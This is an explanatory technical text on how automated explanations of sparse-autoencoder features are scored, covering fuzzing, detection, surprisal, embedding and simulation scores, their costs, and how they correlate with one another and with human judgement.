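In fuzzing, the scorer again gets five texts at a time and returns five digits, but each text has double angle brackets around some of its tokens. The scorer should answer 1 for a text only if every marked token fits the explanation. EleutherAI took the name from software testing, where programmers feed a program faulty input to find its weak points.

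The faulty input has changed since the first version. In July 2024, every text in the fuzzing test was an activating one. EleutherAI drew seven from each decile, marked the active tokens in five of them, and in the other two marked tokens on which the feature was inactive. The number of wrong marks in a text was the average number of marked tokens across all examples. For the "stop" feature, which activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the two kinds might look like this:

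```
Rightly marked:  whatever happens, don't<< stop>> taking the tablets
Wrongly marked:  whatever happens, don't stop taking the<< tablets>>
```

Apart from the marked tokens, the texts match the explanation equally well, so the scorer can answer correctly only by comparing those tokens with the explanation. On correctly marked texts, its answers mostly agreed with those from detection, but EleutherAI wrote that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". The team suspected that the task was too hard for the model, and found this worrying because they had picked the wrong tokens at random, which should have made them easy to spot. The scorer may have answered yes because "don't stop" appeared somewhere in the text, largely ignoring the brackets.

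In the later version, the negatives are non-activating texts with random tokens marked. Neuronpedia, the feature website, describes this version of the score in *eleuther_fuzz*. The test uses ten activating texts from each of ten quantiles and 100 non-activating texts, and both groups are supposed to have the same share of marked tokens. Chen found that the negatives in the stored results have more marks, which could reveal which texts are negatives. The fuzzing prompt in Paulo and colleagues' paper still fits the older version better. It tells the scorer that all the texts contain the feature and that some may have the wrong tokens marked, and one of its solved examples is a football text with brackets around "to the".

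The change makes the test easier and changes what it measures. Suppose again that the explanation is "text about American football" and the feature activates on the names of positions. In the 2024 version, nearly all the texts would be about football, and the explanation wouldn't help the scorer tell right marks from wrong ones, so the score should be about 0.5. In the later version, the scorer could accept every text about football, reject the rest, and get almost everything right without looking at the marks. A high score on the later version therefore doesn't establish that the explanation identifies the right tokens, and in this respect fuzzing has become more like detection.

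The two scores still differ for explanations that name a common token. Suppose a feature activates on "is" only in one kind of sentence, and the explanation is just "the word 'is'". The detection score will be low, because many ordinary texts contain "is" and the scorer will accept them. The fuzzing score will be high, because the random marks in a non-activating text will seldom fall on "is" and the scorer will reject most of these texts. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both scores. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the explanation has the right token but not the right context.

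Delphi's code now includes both versions. According to an EleutherAI code change, the default marks tokens in non-activating texts, while a setting called "active" instead marks inactive tokens in activating texts. *Kronecker Factorization* uses both. Half of its fuzzing examples are correctly marked, a quarter are activating texts with wrong marks, and a quarter are non-activating texts with random marks. Fuzzing scores from different papers may therefore come from rather different tests.

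Neither version is likely to include the case that matters most for the "stop" feature, which is the right word in the wrong context:

```
we made a<< stop>> at the bakery on the way
```

The explanation "the word 'stop'" fits the marked token here, although the feature is inactive. The 2024 version can't produce this example because it uses only activating texts. The later version could, but only if the random draw included a text containing "stop" and a random mark fell on that word. If the mark fell on "bakery" instead, the scorer would correctly reject the text, but this example wouldn't reveal the flaw in the explanation. In July 2024 EleutherAI suggested better ways to build negatives from activating texts, such as replacing the active token with a synonym, or keeping the token and having another language model rewrite the words around it. The second method would test for this kind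 of mistake.

### Surprisal scoring

Surprisal scoring starts from the idea that a good description of a text makes the text easier to predict. The scorer is a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training to follow instructions, and it isn't asked any questions. Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B.

The prompt begins with several descriptions, each followed by three sentences that fit it. One is "Sentences containing digits forming a four-digit year", followed by three snippets with dates. The pattern should lead the model to expect that sentences match the description above them. Next comes the explanation under test, and after it the text $\mathbf{x}$. The researcher reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of $\mathbf{x}$, and adds up the logarithms to get the log-probability of the whole text. The same procedure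 with a dummy explanation, "Various unrelated sentences", gives a second log-probability. The difference between them is the information value of the explanation $\mathbf{z}$ for this text:

$$V(\mathbf{x}) = \log p(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{z}) - \log p(\mathbf{x}\mid\tilde{\mathbf{z}}),$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ is the dummy. The score is the AUROC of $V$, that is, the probability that a random activating text has a higher information value than a random non-activating one.

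The dummy is necessary because some texts are much easier to predict than others whatever the description. Here is an example for the "stop" feature, with invented log-probabilities:

| Text | Activates the feature | With the dummy | With the explanation | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop taking the tablets | yes | −41 | −37 | 4 |
| They won't stop asking about it | yes | −30 | −29.5 | 0.5 |
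| The council approved the budget | no | −28 | −29 | −1 |
| He can't find his keys again | no | −33 | −32 | 1 |

Of the four possible pairs of an activating and a non-activating text, the activating text has the higher information value in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair "They won't stop asking about it" and "He can't find his keys again", where the explanation helped the model more with the non-activating text, perhaps because it made the model expect a contraction. If the texts were ranked only by their log-probability with the explanation, the activating text would rank higher in just one of the four pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.25. The sentence about the council is more predictable than the one about tablets.

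AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers. Paulo and colleagues say that a correct explanation should make activating texts easier to predict while leaving the others about the same, but AUROC doesn't measure whether it does. The AUROC could still be 1 if the explanation made every text harder to predict than the dummy did, as long as the increase was slightly smaller for the activating texts.

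The score probably also works better for topics than for single words. An explanation about banking can raise the probability of a dozen words in a text about a bank, but one about the word "stop" can raise only the probability of "stop" and perhaps of "don't", while small random changes in the probabilities of the other thirty tokens add noise to the sum. Paulo and colleagues think their version could be improved, because its results agree least with the other scores.

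### Embedding scoring

The score that takes the least compute uses the explanation as a search query over a mix of activating texts and randomly selected non-activating texts. It relies on an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Search engines use such models to find documents that match a query. If the explanation is good, the activating texts should rank above the non-activating ones.

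The query starts with a fixed instruction, "Retrieve sentences that could be related to the interpretation", followed by the explanation. The embedding model turns it into a vector $\mathbf{q}$ and each text into a vector $\mathbf{d}$. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score is the AUROC of these cosines. Paulo and colleagues used Stella-400M, a model with 400 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter embedding model gave similar scores, though they consider the question under-investigated.

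This procedure involves no reasoning about whether a text satisfies the explanation. The embedding model represents each text as a single vector, which suits a feature for a topic such as banking. For the "stop" feature, the query describes two words in a certain order, but the activating texts may be about medicine, football or the weather and have nothing else in common. The correct explanation of such a feature can easily get a low embedding score. An explanation that names the right topic but the wrong words may score well.

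### Random negatives favour broad explanations

All four scores depend on which non-activating texts are in the test. EleutherAI considered one explanation of the "stop" feature that is too broad, "the word 'stop'", and one that is too narrow, "'stop' after 'don't'", which misses "won't stop". The invented numbers below show how the choice of non-activating texts determines which explanation scores worse.

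Suppose two tests use the same 100 activating texts, 60 containing "don't stop" and 40 containing "won't stop". Suppose also that the scorer applies each explanation literally and without error. In the first test, the negatives are 100 random non-activating texts, one of which mentions a bus stop. In the second test, all 100 negatives contain the word "stop", but never after "don't" or "won't".

| Explanation | Activating texts accepted | Random negatives accepted | Balanced accuracy | "Stop" negatives accepted | Balanced accuracy |
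|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 100 | 1 | 0.995 | 100 | 0.50 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

With random negatives, the broad explanation scores nearly 0.2 higher than the narrow one and almost as high as the correct one. Without the single text about a bus stop, the broad and correct explanations would have tied. With the harder negatives, the broad explanation scores at chance level, well below the narrow one.

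An explanation's score falls by half the share of activating texts it misses, plus half the share of negatives it wrongly fits. The explanation that is too narrow misses 40 per cent of activating texts here, so it loses 20 percentage points. With random negatives, an explanation that is too broad would have to fit 40 per cent of all ordinary text to lose as much, and very few are that vague. An explainer tuned to raise these scores would therefore learn to leave out uncertain conditions.

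In its post, the EleutherAI team acknowledged that random counterexamples are "a weak signal for precision", the share of accepted texts that really activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues add in an appendix to the paper that most features are active in less than 0.1 per cent of the data. The token that a feature responds to will therefore seldom appear in a random counterexample, so the test can't show whether the feature responds to the token everywhere or only in a certain context. Paulo and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

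EleutherAI also had some evidence that real explanations were too broad. In another test, generation scoring, a language model wrote ten texts to fit an explanation, and the team checked whether they activated the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, the texts did not activate it. The team suggested that the model may have written poor examples or that the explanations may have left out a necessary part of the context. For example, a model given only the explanation "the word 'stop'" would often write about bus stops, even if the feature activated only on other uses of the word.

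Hard negatives correct this bias, but they make the score harder to interpret. If only 50 of the 100 negatives in the second test had contained "stop", the broad explanation would have scored 0.75 instead of 0.50. The score depends on how hard the negatives are, which varies with the feature and the method of finding them. If one feature's explanation scores 0.75 on its hard negatives and another's scores 0.80 on its own, we can't tell from those scores which explanation is better.

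### When the feature is rare

Even a very high score on random negatives is weak evidence of how an explanation would do on ordinary text, because activating texts are far more common in the test. Suppose a feature is active in one in ten thousand texts, and a classifier accepts every activating text and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others. The broad "stop" explanation had these acceptance rates in the first test, where its balanced accuracy was 0.995.

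In a million texts, 100 activate the feature and 999,900 don't. The classifier accepts all of the 100, along with 9,999 of the others. Of the 10,099 texts that it accepts, only 100 activate the feature, so when it says yes it is right about 1 per cent of the time. In general, for a feature that is active in a share $p$ of texts,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f},$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the share of non-activating texts that the classifier wrongly accepts. For the classifier to be right half the time when $p$ is 0.01 per cent, $f$ has to be about 0.01 per cent as well.

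Balanced accuracy barely changes with errors on this scale. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calculates how various scores change when someone randomly adds wrong labels to a perfect or imperfect labelling, or removes right ones. Its formulas apply directly here. Suppose a feature activates on one text in ten thousand, and an explanation fits exactly those texts. If the explanation is broadened until it fits as many wrong texts as right ones, its precision halves, but its balanced accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.99995. If the explanation instead becomes too narrow and misses half of the activating texts, its balanced accuracy drops to 0.75.

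According to EleutherAI's documentation, delphi also reports the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity in a single number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}.$$

This isn't a remedy if the precision comes from a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. In the first "stop" test, the broad explanation accepted 101 texts, of which 100 were right, so its F1 is 0.995, compared with 0.75 for the narrow explanation. At the feature's natural frequency of one in ten thousand, the broad explanation's F1 would be only 0.02, while the narrow one's would still be 0.75 if it really never accepts a wrong text.

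How much this matters depends on the use. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is good enough for a researcher who already knows that a feature is active on some text and wants to know what it might stand for. Someone who used it to predict which new texts will activate the feature would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Drawing more random negatives can't easily extend the test to this second use. If a scorer makes no mistakes on 100 random negatives, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence limit. To show that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, the scorer would have to make no mistakes on about 30,000 random negatives, three hundred times as many as Paulo and colleagues used for each feature.

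## What scoring costs, and what cheap scoring was used for

Testing one explanation on 100 texts takes about 17,000 input tokens with detection. The scorer reads five texts at a time, so there are 20 prompts, and about 600 of the 850 tokens in each prompt are the same instructions and solved examples. The answers come to only 240 tokens. Paulo and colleagues made the same count for fuzzing and for both forms of simulation, and estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

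| Test | Input tokens per feature | Repeated part of the input | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama | Cost with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

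Embedding scoring is cheaper than any of these. It takes 4,000 input tokens per feature, so scoring 100,000 features costs about $50 at $0.13 per million tokens.

The paper doesn't give the token prices behind the table, but $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens reproduce the Claude column. At those prices, token-by-token simulation for 100,000 features costs $149,070 for 49.69 billion input tokens and $70,050 for 4.67 billion output tokens, or $219,120 in total. The Llama column fits prices of about $0.34 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens.

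### How much cheaper the new tests are

With Llama as the scorer, all-at-once simulation costs five to six times as much as fuzzing and detection, and token-by-token simulation costs about 30 times as much. With Claude, token-by-token simulation costs 35 to 40 times as much as fuzzing and detection, because it produces so many output tokens and Claude's output is expensive.

The factor of five applies to researchers who run an open model themselves. Closed models don't reveal the probabilities that all-at-once simulation needs, so researchers who pay to use one have to simulate token by token, and for them the factor is 30 or more. The $31,500 price for all-at-once simulation with Claude is therefore hypothetical.

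Paulo and colleagues think the fairest comparison is between the new tests on Llama and simulation on Claude. The two models give similar fuzzing and detection scores, but Claude is better at simulation, with a median score of 0.33 against Llama's 0.29 for the same explanations. The new tests on Llama cost $676, while simulation on Claude costs $219,100, more than 300 times as much. This comparison only makes sense for someone who would pay for Claude to get slightly better simulations.

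Reusing the repeated part of the prompts narrows the cost gap between fuzzing and simulation on Llama. If those tokens cost nothing, fuzzing would cost about $190, all-at-once simulation about $590 (3 times as much) and token-by-token simulation about $3,400 (18 times as much).

### Scoring costs more than explaining

Scoring explanations costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing them costs $200 per million features, compared with $5,880 for detection on 100 texts and $6,760 for fuzzing. The $200 looks too low, since the 40 examples in each explainer prompt contain 1,280 tokens, which would cost over $400 per million features at the Llama price in the table. But even at $600, either test would cost about ten times as much as the explanations.

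The paper's main comparisons used twice as many texts as assumed in the table. Running both fuzzing and detection on that many texts would cost about $25,000 per million features with Llama. Scoring the 5.5 million features in the 131,000-feature Gemma SAEs this way would cost about $139,000, whereas explaining them would cost $1,100 by the paper's estimate.

Scoring also cost more than explanation in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025), which used the pipeline on 540 features with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the explainer. The team paid about $5 for the explanations and $45 for detection and fuzzing on 100 texts each. Scoring therefore cost a little over 8 cents per feature. The prices in the table work out to 1.3 cents per feature for both tests with Llama and 11.7 cents with Claude.

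### The July 2024 estimate

EleutherAI's first announcement gave much lower totals. EleutherAI wrote that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. The post also listed the cost of each step per million features, at prices from 30 July 2024:

| Step | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
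|---|---|---|
| Explanation | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing on five texts | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation on five texts | $4,700 | $96,000 |

The post differs from the later paper mainly in the number of texts. One explanation and one five-text test with Claude cost $5,940 per million features, or $8,910 for 1.5 million, which is close to the advertised $8,500. Multiplying the post's scoring costs by 20 for the extra texts and dividing by 10 to get from a million features to 100,000 gives $5,080 for detection and $192,000 for simulation, not far from the paper's $5,500 and $219,100.

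The two accounts agree on the price of a judgement but not on how many judgements a score needs. Accuracy on five texts can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so it gives little information about a single explanation. EleutherAI's experiments in the post used 70 texts per feature for each test. Running detection with Claude on 70 texts for each of the 1.5 million features would have cost about $53,000.

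The post also reports running times on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. With a compressed Llama 3 70B, generating an explanation took 3.1 seconds and testing it on five texts took 4.3 seconds. If the prompts ran one after another, explaining 100,000 features would take less than four days, and testing each explanation on 100 texts would take about 99 days. Running many prompts at once would shorten both.

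All these dollar figures use 2024 prices, and prices for language models change quickly. The token counts are more durable. If a model costs $p$ dollars per million input tokens and $q$ dollars per million output tokens, scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts costs

$$\text{detection} = 1{,}700\,p + 24\,q, \qquad \text{token-by-token simulation} = 49{,}690\,p + 4{,}670\,q.$$

If input and output prices fall by the same proportion, all the tests get cheaper, but the ratio between their costs stays the same. That ratio depends only on how much more the provider charges for output than for input.

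### Explanations for millions of features, scores for samples

With the paper, Paulo and colleagues released explanations for several families of SAEs, in collaboration with Neuronpedia. For Gemma 2 9B, the explanations cover SAEs with 16,000 and 131,000 features on the residual stream, and SAEs with 16,000 features on the MLP outputs. For Llama 3.1 8B, they cover SAEs with 262,000 features on both the residual stream and the MLP outputs. The Gemma SAEs alone have about 6.9 million features over the model's 42 layers, although some have no explanation because they were never active in the text sample.

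At the paper's prices, fuzzing all of those Gemma explanations on 100 texts would cost about $47,000 with Llama. The paper's comparisons instead use samples of several hundred features. In a typical comparison, fuzzing and detection for 500 features, on 200 texts each, cost about $13 with Llama. This low cost made it practical to repeat the test for every SAE, prompt and explainer the team wanted to compare.

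They used it to compare whole SAEs with each other and with ordinary neurons. Neurons in these models are rarely at exactly zero, so asking whether a neuron is active needs some cut-off. The team kept only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token and treated the rest as inactive. These are the median scores:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
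| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE with 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The clearest result is that explanations of SAE features score higher than explanations of neurons, by at least 0.11 in Gemma and at least 0.24 in Llama, where the neuron explanations do barely better than chance. Keeping fewer neurons helps a little, but the gap remains even with 32 active neurons per token, which is about as sparse as the SAEs, so sparsity alone can't explain it.

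The larger Gemma SAE's advantage over the smaller one is much less certain. A larger share of its features were too rare in the text sample for the team to test, so the median excludes them, and they might well have scored differently. Random negatives may also favour the larger SAE, because they are even less likely to reveal a condition missing from an explanation when features respond to narrower kinds of text.

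An SAE's position in the model has a small effect on its scores. In Llama, residual-stream features scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than MLP features. In the 131,000-feature Gemma SAEs, with around 300 explanations per layer, scores were lower in the earliest layers and then stayed roughly constant. The comparison between Gemma and Llama is harder to interpret, because EleutherAI trained the Llama SAEs on RedPajama-v2, the same data set that supplied the test texts. The 2025 study that favoured transcoders over SAEs also used the scores to compare the two.

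### Scores on Neuronpedia and in SAEBench

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing scores for individual explanations, so visitors can see how well a feature's explanation did on that test. It runs the scorer at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to the model's answers, and uses 200 texts per score. That is twice as many texts as in the cost table, so each explanation would cost about 1.4 cents to score at the 2024 Llama price.

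Recent explanations on the site include "Farming and agriculture" and one of about 70 words on the uses of "trend" and related words. Fuzzing does not factor in length. An explanation that lists many cases may help the scorer but make the feature harder for a person to understand. Paulo and colleagues think shorter explanations are generally more useful and planned to include length in later measures.

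Developers of SAEs want to know whether a new training method gives better features on average, which a single feature's score can't show. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this purpose, *SAEBench*, and applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One of its eight measures is a detection-style test. GPT-4o mini writes an explanation for each of 1,000 features per SAE, then judges 14 texts of 128 tokens for each feature: two on which the feature is most active, two drawn with a preference for strong activations, and ten random ones. The test takes about nine minutes per SAE.

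SAEBench scores 1,000 features on 14 texts each, rather than fewer features on more texts. Fourteen texts are too few to judge a particular explanation, but the errors largely average out across the features, so the choice is sensible for ranking SAEs. However, the test favours strong activations over weak ones.

The SAEBench score also has a different scale from EleutherAI's. It is the share of correct answers, and ten of the 14 texts are random, so a scorer that rejected every text could get about 0.71, compared with 0.5 in balanced accuracy. An SAEBench score of 0.75 is therefore much less impressive than a median of 0.75 in the EleutherAI paper.

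In SAEBench, automated interpretability scores generally rose as Karvonen and colleagues increased SAE size from 4,000 to 65,000 features, consistent with EleutherAI's result for Gemma. Sparser SAEs often scored higher too. But the researchers note that these scores often fail to distinguish between SAE designs, and some of their other measures got worse as the SAEs grew.

One of these is feature absorption. A feature for words that begin with S may be active on 95 per cent of such words and inactive on the rest, because more specific features are active on those instead. "Words beginning with S" would still be the obvious explanation. Fuzzing with random negatives would rarely detect the fault, since the random marks would have to fall on one of the exceptions. Absorption increased with size in most autoencoder designs, so interpretability scores can rise even as some features become less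 reliable.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) measures interpretability with the SAEBench score to test whether more interpretable SAEs are also more useful. Any answer depends on whether that score really measures interpretability and whether such comparisons give the same result when repeated.

### Scores as a check in other studies

With a standard test available, other groups could check that a new method hadn't made features less interpretable. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE for several neighbouring layers instead of one per layer, which cut training computation by up to half. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to explain and score 64 sampled features per SAE, and found detection and fuzzing scores as good as those of ordinary SAEs, or slightly better.

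With only 64 features, this check can detect only fairly large losses. If the scores vary as much as in EleutherAI's experiments, the average for one SAE has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so a real loss of 0.03 could easily go unnoticed. Averaging over several SAEs helps. Ghilardi and colleagues point out that interpreting features can still cost thousands of dollars, which they treat as another reason to train fewer SAEs.

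Andrylie and colleagues studied 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B that are active mainly in one of 15 languages. Each feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the examples in that language. The median scores were 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Because these scores are within the range that EleutherAI had reported for other models, the team concluded that the features are interpretable and that most of the explanations are faithful.

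In the results behind this conclusion, precision averaged 0.85, so most of the texts that the scorer accepted did activate the feature. Recall averaged only 0.64, which means the scorer missed over a third of the activating texts. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the low recall to using the 40 strongest examples in each explainer prompt, a weakness that EleutherAI had already found.

One of the team's features is an extreme case of this. It counts as specific to Japanese because it is active so often in Japanese text, yet it also responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words. An explainer given only the strongest examples may describe the Bulgarian cases and leave out the far more numerous Japanese ones. The team warns that its explanations may be biased in this way.

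The precision of 0.85 also comes from a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. Combined with the recall of 0.64, it implies that the scorer wrongly labelled about 11 per cent of the non-activating texts as activating. If a feature were active in only one text in 15, as a perfectly language-specific feature would be in a corpus split equally among the 15 languages, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.29.

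### Rewriting part of a model from its explanations

A more demanding use of explanations is to replace the features with them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with one layer of Pythia 160M, a small EleutherAI model. If the explanations contained everything important about the features, a language model should be able to use them to predict which features are active, and the original model should work almost normally with those predictions.

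They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to imitate the MLP block in the model's sixth layer, allowing only 32 features to be active on each token. They used Delphi's pipeline to generate an explanation for each feature. Given a text and an explanation, Llama 3 8B Instruct then rated, from 0 to 9, how strongly the last token fitted the explanation. As in all-at-once simulation, the predicted activation was the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings. After repeating this for every feature, they kept the 32 highest predictions and used the transcoder's output directions to turn them into a vector for the original model.

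The raw predictions were unusable because Llama predicted high activations far too often. The team corrected this with quantile normalization, which ranks the predictions for each feature and replaces each one with the true activation at the same rank, taken from a sample of 10 million tokens. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, only the highest thousandth of its predictions stay above zero. This corrects how often each feature is predicted to be active, but not where.

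Even with this correction, the result was largely negative. The model predicted text about as badly as when the team set the MLP block's output to zero. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, matched that of a version of Pythia 10 to 15 per cent of the way through training. Part of the increase in loss came from the transcoder, which alone raised it to the level of a version about 25 per cent of the way through training. A similar experiment with an SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

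The team also replaced only some of the features with predictions and used the true activations for the others. When they chose the features at random, the model did worse than if they had set the corresponding part of the output to zero. The model did better when they chose the features with the highest detection scores, and explanations with high scores gave more accurate predictions. So the detection score is some guide to how useful an explanation is for this task, but even the best-scoring explanations gave the model hardly any advantage over having no prediction.

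Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the low specificity of the explanations. With 32,768 features, of which 32 are active, even a specificity of 99 per cent would produce over 300 false activations per token. They measured a specificity of about 80 per cent, which means more than 6,500 false activations per token. An explanation with that specificity and a sensitivity of 70 per cent still has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, about the median in EleutherAI's comparisons. Quantile normalization removes most of the false activations, but also many of the correct ones.

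Some of the failure may be due to the method rather than the explanations. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and EleutherAI had found that smaller scorers get lower scores from the same explanations. The correction also needs a lot of data. An average feature is active on only about ten of the 10,000 texts, too few to estimate how Llama's high ratings are distributed. When the team corrected the predictions with the true activations from the same 10,000 texts, the rewritten model did beat the version with zeros. This correction used information about the test texts that no explanation supplied, but the team expects that a sample of 100,000 texts would bring a similar improvement.

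The researchers didn't have the resources to check this. The experiment with 10,000 texts already needed 327 million predictions, enough to test about 3.3 million explanations on 100 texts each.

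## Agreement with simulation scores and with human judgement

The new scores take little compute, but that is only useful if they measure something researchers care about. To test this, Paulo and colleagues compared the new scores with simulation scores for the same explanations, and compared all five scores with human ratings.

### Correlation with simulation

The team compared the scores with simulation on 800 explanations of features from four layers of the 131,000-feature Gemma 2 9B SAE, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts for each. They calculated Spearman correlations, which compare only the order in which two scores rank the explanations. Ranks are useful here because the scales differ so much, with the median explanation getting 0.76 on fuzzing but only 0.29 on simulation.

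Fuzzing scores had the highest correlation with simulation scores, at 0.75, followed by detection at 0.44, embedding at 0.28 and surprisal at 0.15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is 56 per cent for fuzzing, 19 per cent for detection and 2 per cent for surprisal. With 800 explanations, chance can't account for the differences between the four methods.

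Another version of the paper has ordinary Pearson correlations between all five scores, for 600 explanations from four layers of the same SAE:

| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Fuzzing | | 1 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Detection | | | 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 1 | 0.79 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 1 |

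In this order, each score correlates most strongly with its neighbours and steadily less with scores further away. Fuzzing correlates about as strongly with detection as with simulation, while surprisal and simulation, at the two ends, are almost uncorrelated.

The team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulate 100 features, and all the correlations with simulation scores rose slightly. Claude is the better simulator, so some of the disagreement may have come from Llama's simulation errors rather than from the new scores. The rise could also be chance, since a correlation of 0.44 measured on 100 features has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.59.

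### Which token, and which text

Paulo and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each test requires. Nearly all tokens have an activation of zero, so a simulator's score depends mostly on finding the active ones. Fuzzing also depends on whether the explanation fits particular tokens. Detection, embedding and surprisal scoring each produce one answer or number for a whole text, so the explanation only has to pick out the right texts.

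A calculation shows how little identifying the right texts raises a simulation score. Suppose there are 200 texts of 32 tokens each, and the feature activates in 100 of them, on exactly one token per text and always with the same strength. One explanation lets a scorer recognise every activating text but doesn't indicate which token activates, so a simulator predicts the same positive value for every token in those texts. Another explanation identifies the right token but omits a condition, so the simulator marks the correct token in every activating text but also marks one wrong token in half of the non-activating texts.

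| Explanation | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Right texts, no clue about the token | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Right token, but also fits half of the non-activating texts | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Detection and simulation rank these explanations in opposite orders, so a low correlation between their scores on a mixture of such explanations wouldn't mean that either test was faulty.

Chen gives a formula that separates the two parts of a simulation score:

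$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_{\text{true}})(1-B_{\text{sim}})} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_{\text{true}}B_{\text{sim}}}.$$

Here $B_{\text{true}}$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between the texts' averages, and $B_{\text{sim}}$ is the same share for the simulated activations. The correlation $r_{\text{between}}$ compares the texts' true and simulated averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ compares the activations within texts, after subtracting each text's average. The second term cannot exceed $\sqrt{B_{\text{true}}}$. This limit is 0.13 in the example above, so even perfect knowledge of the right texts can add no more than that.

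Chen found much the same on real SAE features. One test used 49 features of GPT-2 small, each with five activating and five random passages of ordinary web text. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It scored 0.331 on average, of which 0.285 came from differences within passages and only 0.045 from differences between them.

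Simulation scores depended more on differences between texts for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's study than for the Gemma features. The test texts for these neurons mix the strongest activations with random ones. A predictor that knew only each text's true average activation, and nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288 on average, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4, but 0.027 of this came from differences between texts. A better simulation score on this data is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is better at finding the active tokens. The greater dependence on differences between texts might also make detection agree more closely with simulation for these neurons than for the Gemma features.

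The argument about fuzzing is strongest when the wrongly marked texts also activate the feature. One version of the paper and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* both describe fuzzing this way. The agreement with simulation may be weaker with delphi's current default.

### The earlier result

In July 2024, EleutherAI had reported a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between simulation and the average of the detection and fuzzing scores. This sounds lower than the later figure for fuzzing, but the two results fit together well. If fuzzing and detection scores are about equally spread out, the correlations in the table above imply that their average has a correlation with simulation of

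$$\frac{0.70 + 0.45}{\sqrt{2 + 2\times 0.74}} \approx 0.62.$$

The average had simply hidden how differently the two scores behave.

In its 2024 experiments, EleutherAI found no correlation between fuzzing and detection scores for explanations written from randomly sampled examples, but the later table gives a correlation of 0.74. The scorer in the earlier experiments failed to recognise wrongly marked texts, so the fuzzing scores gave little information about half of what the test was meant to measure. The model under study and the SAEs also changed, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most.

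### Agreement across features and between explainers

All of these correlations compare explanations of *different* features. Explanations of features that are easy to describe, for instance because they respond to a single distinctive word, will score well on almost any test, while explanations of features with no clear pattern will score badly on all of them. Two scores can therefore correlate strongly across features even if they rank two explanations of the same feature differently.

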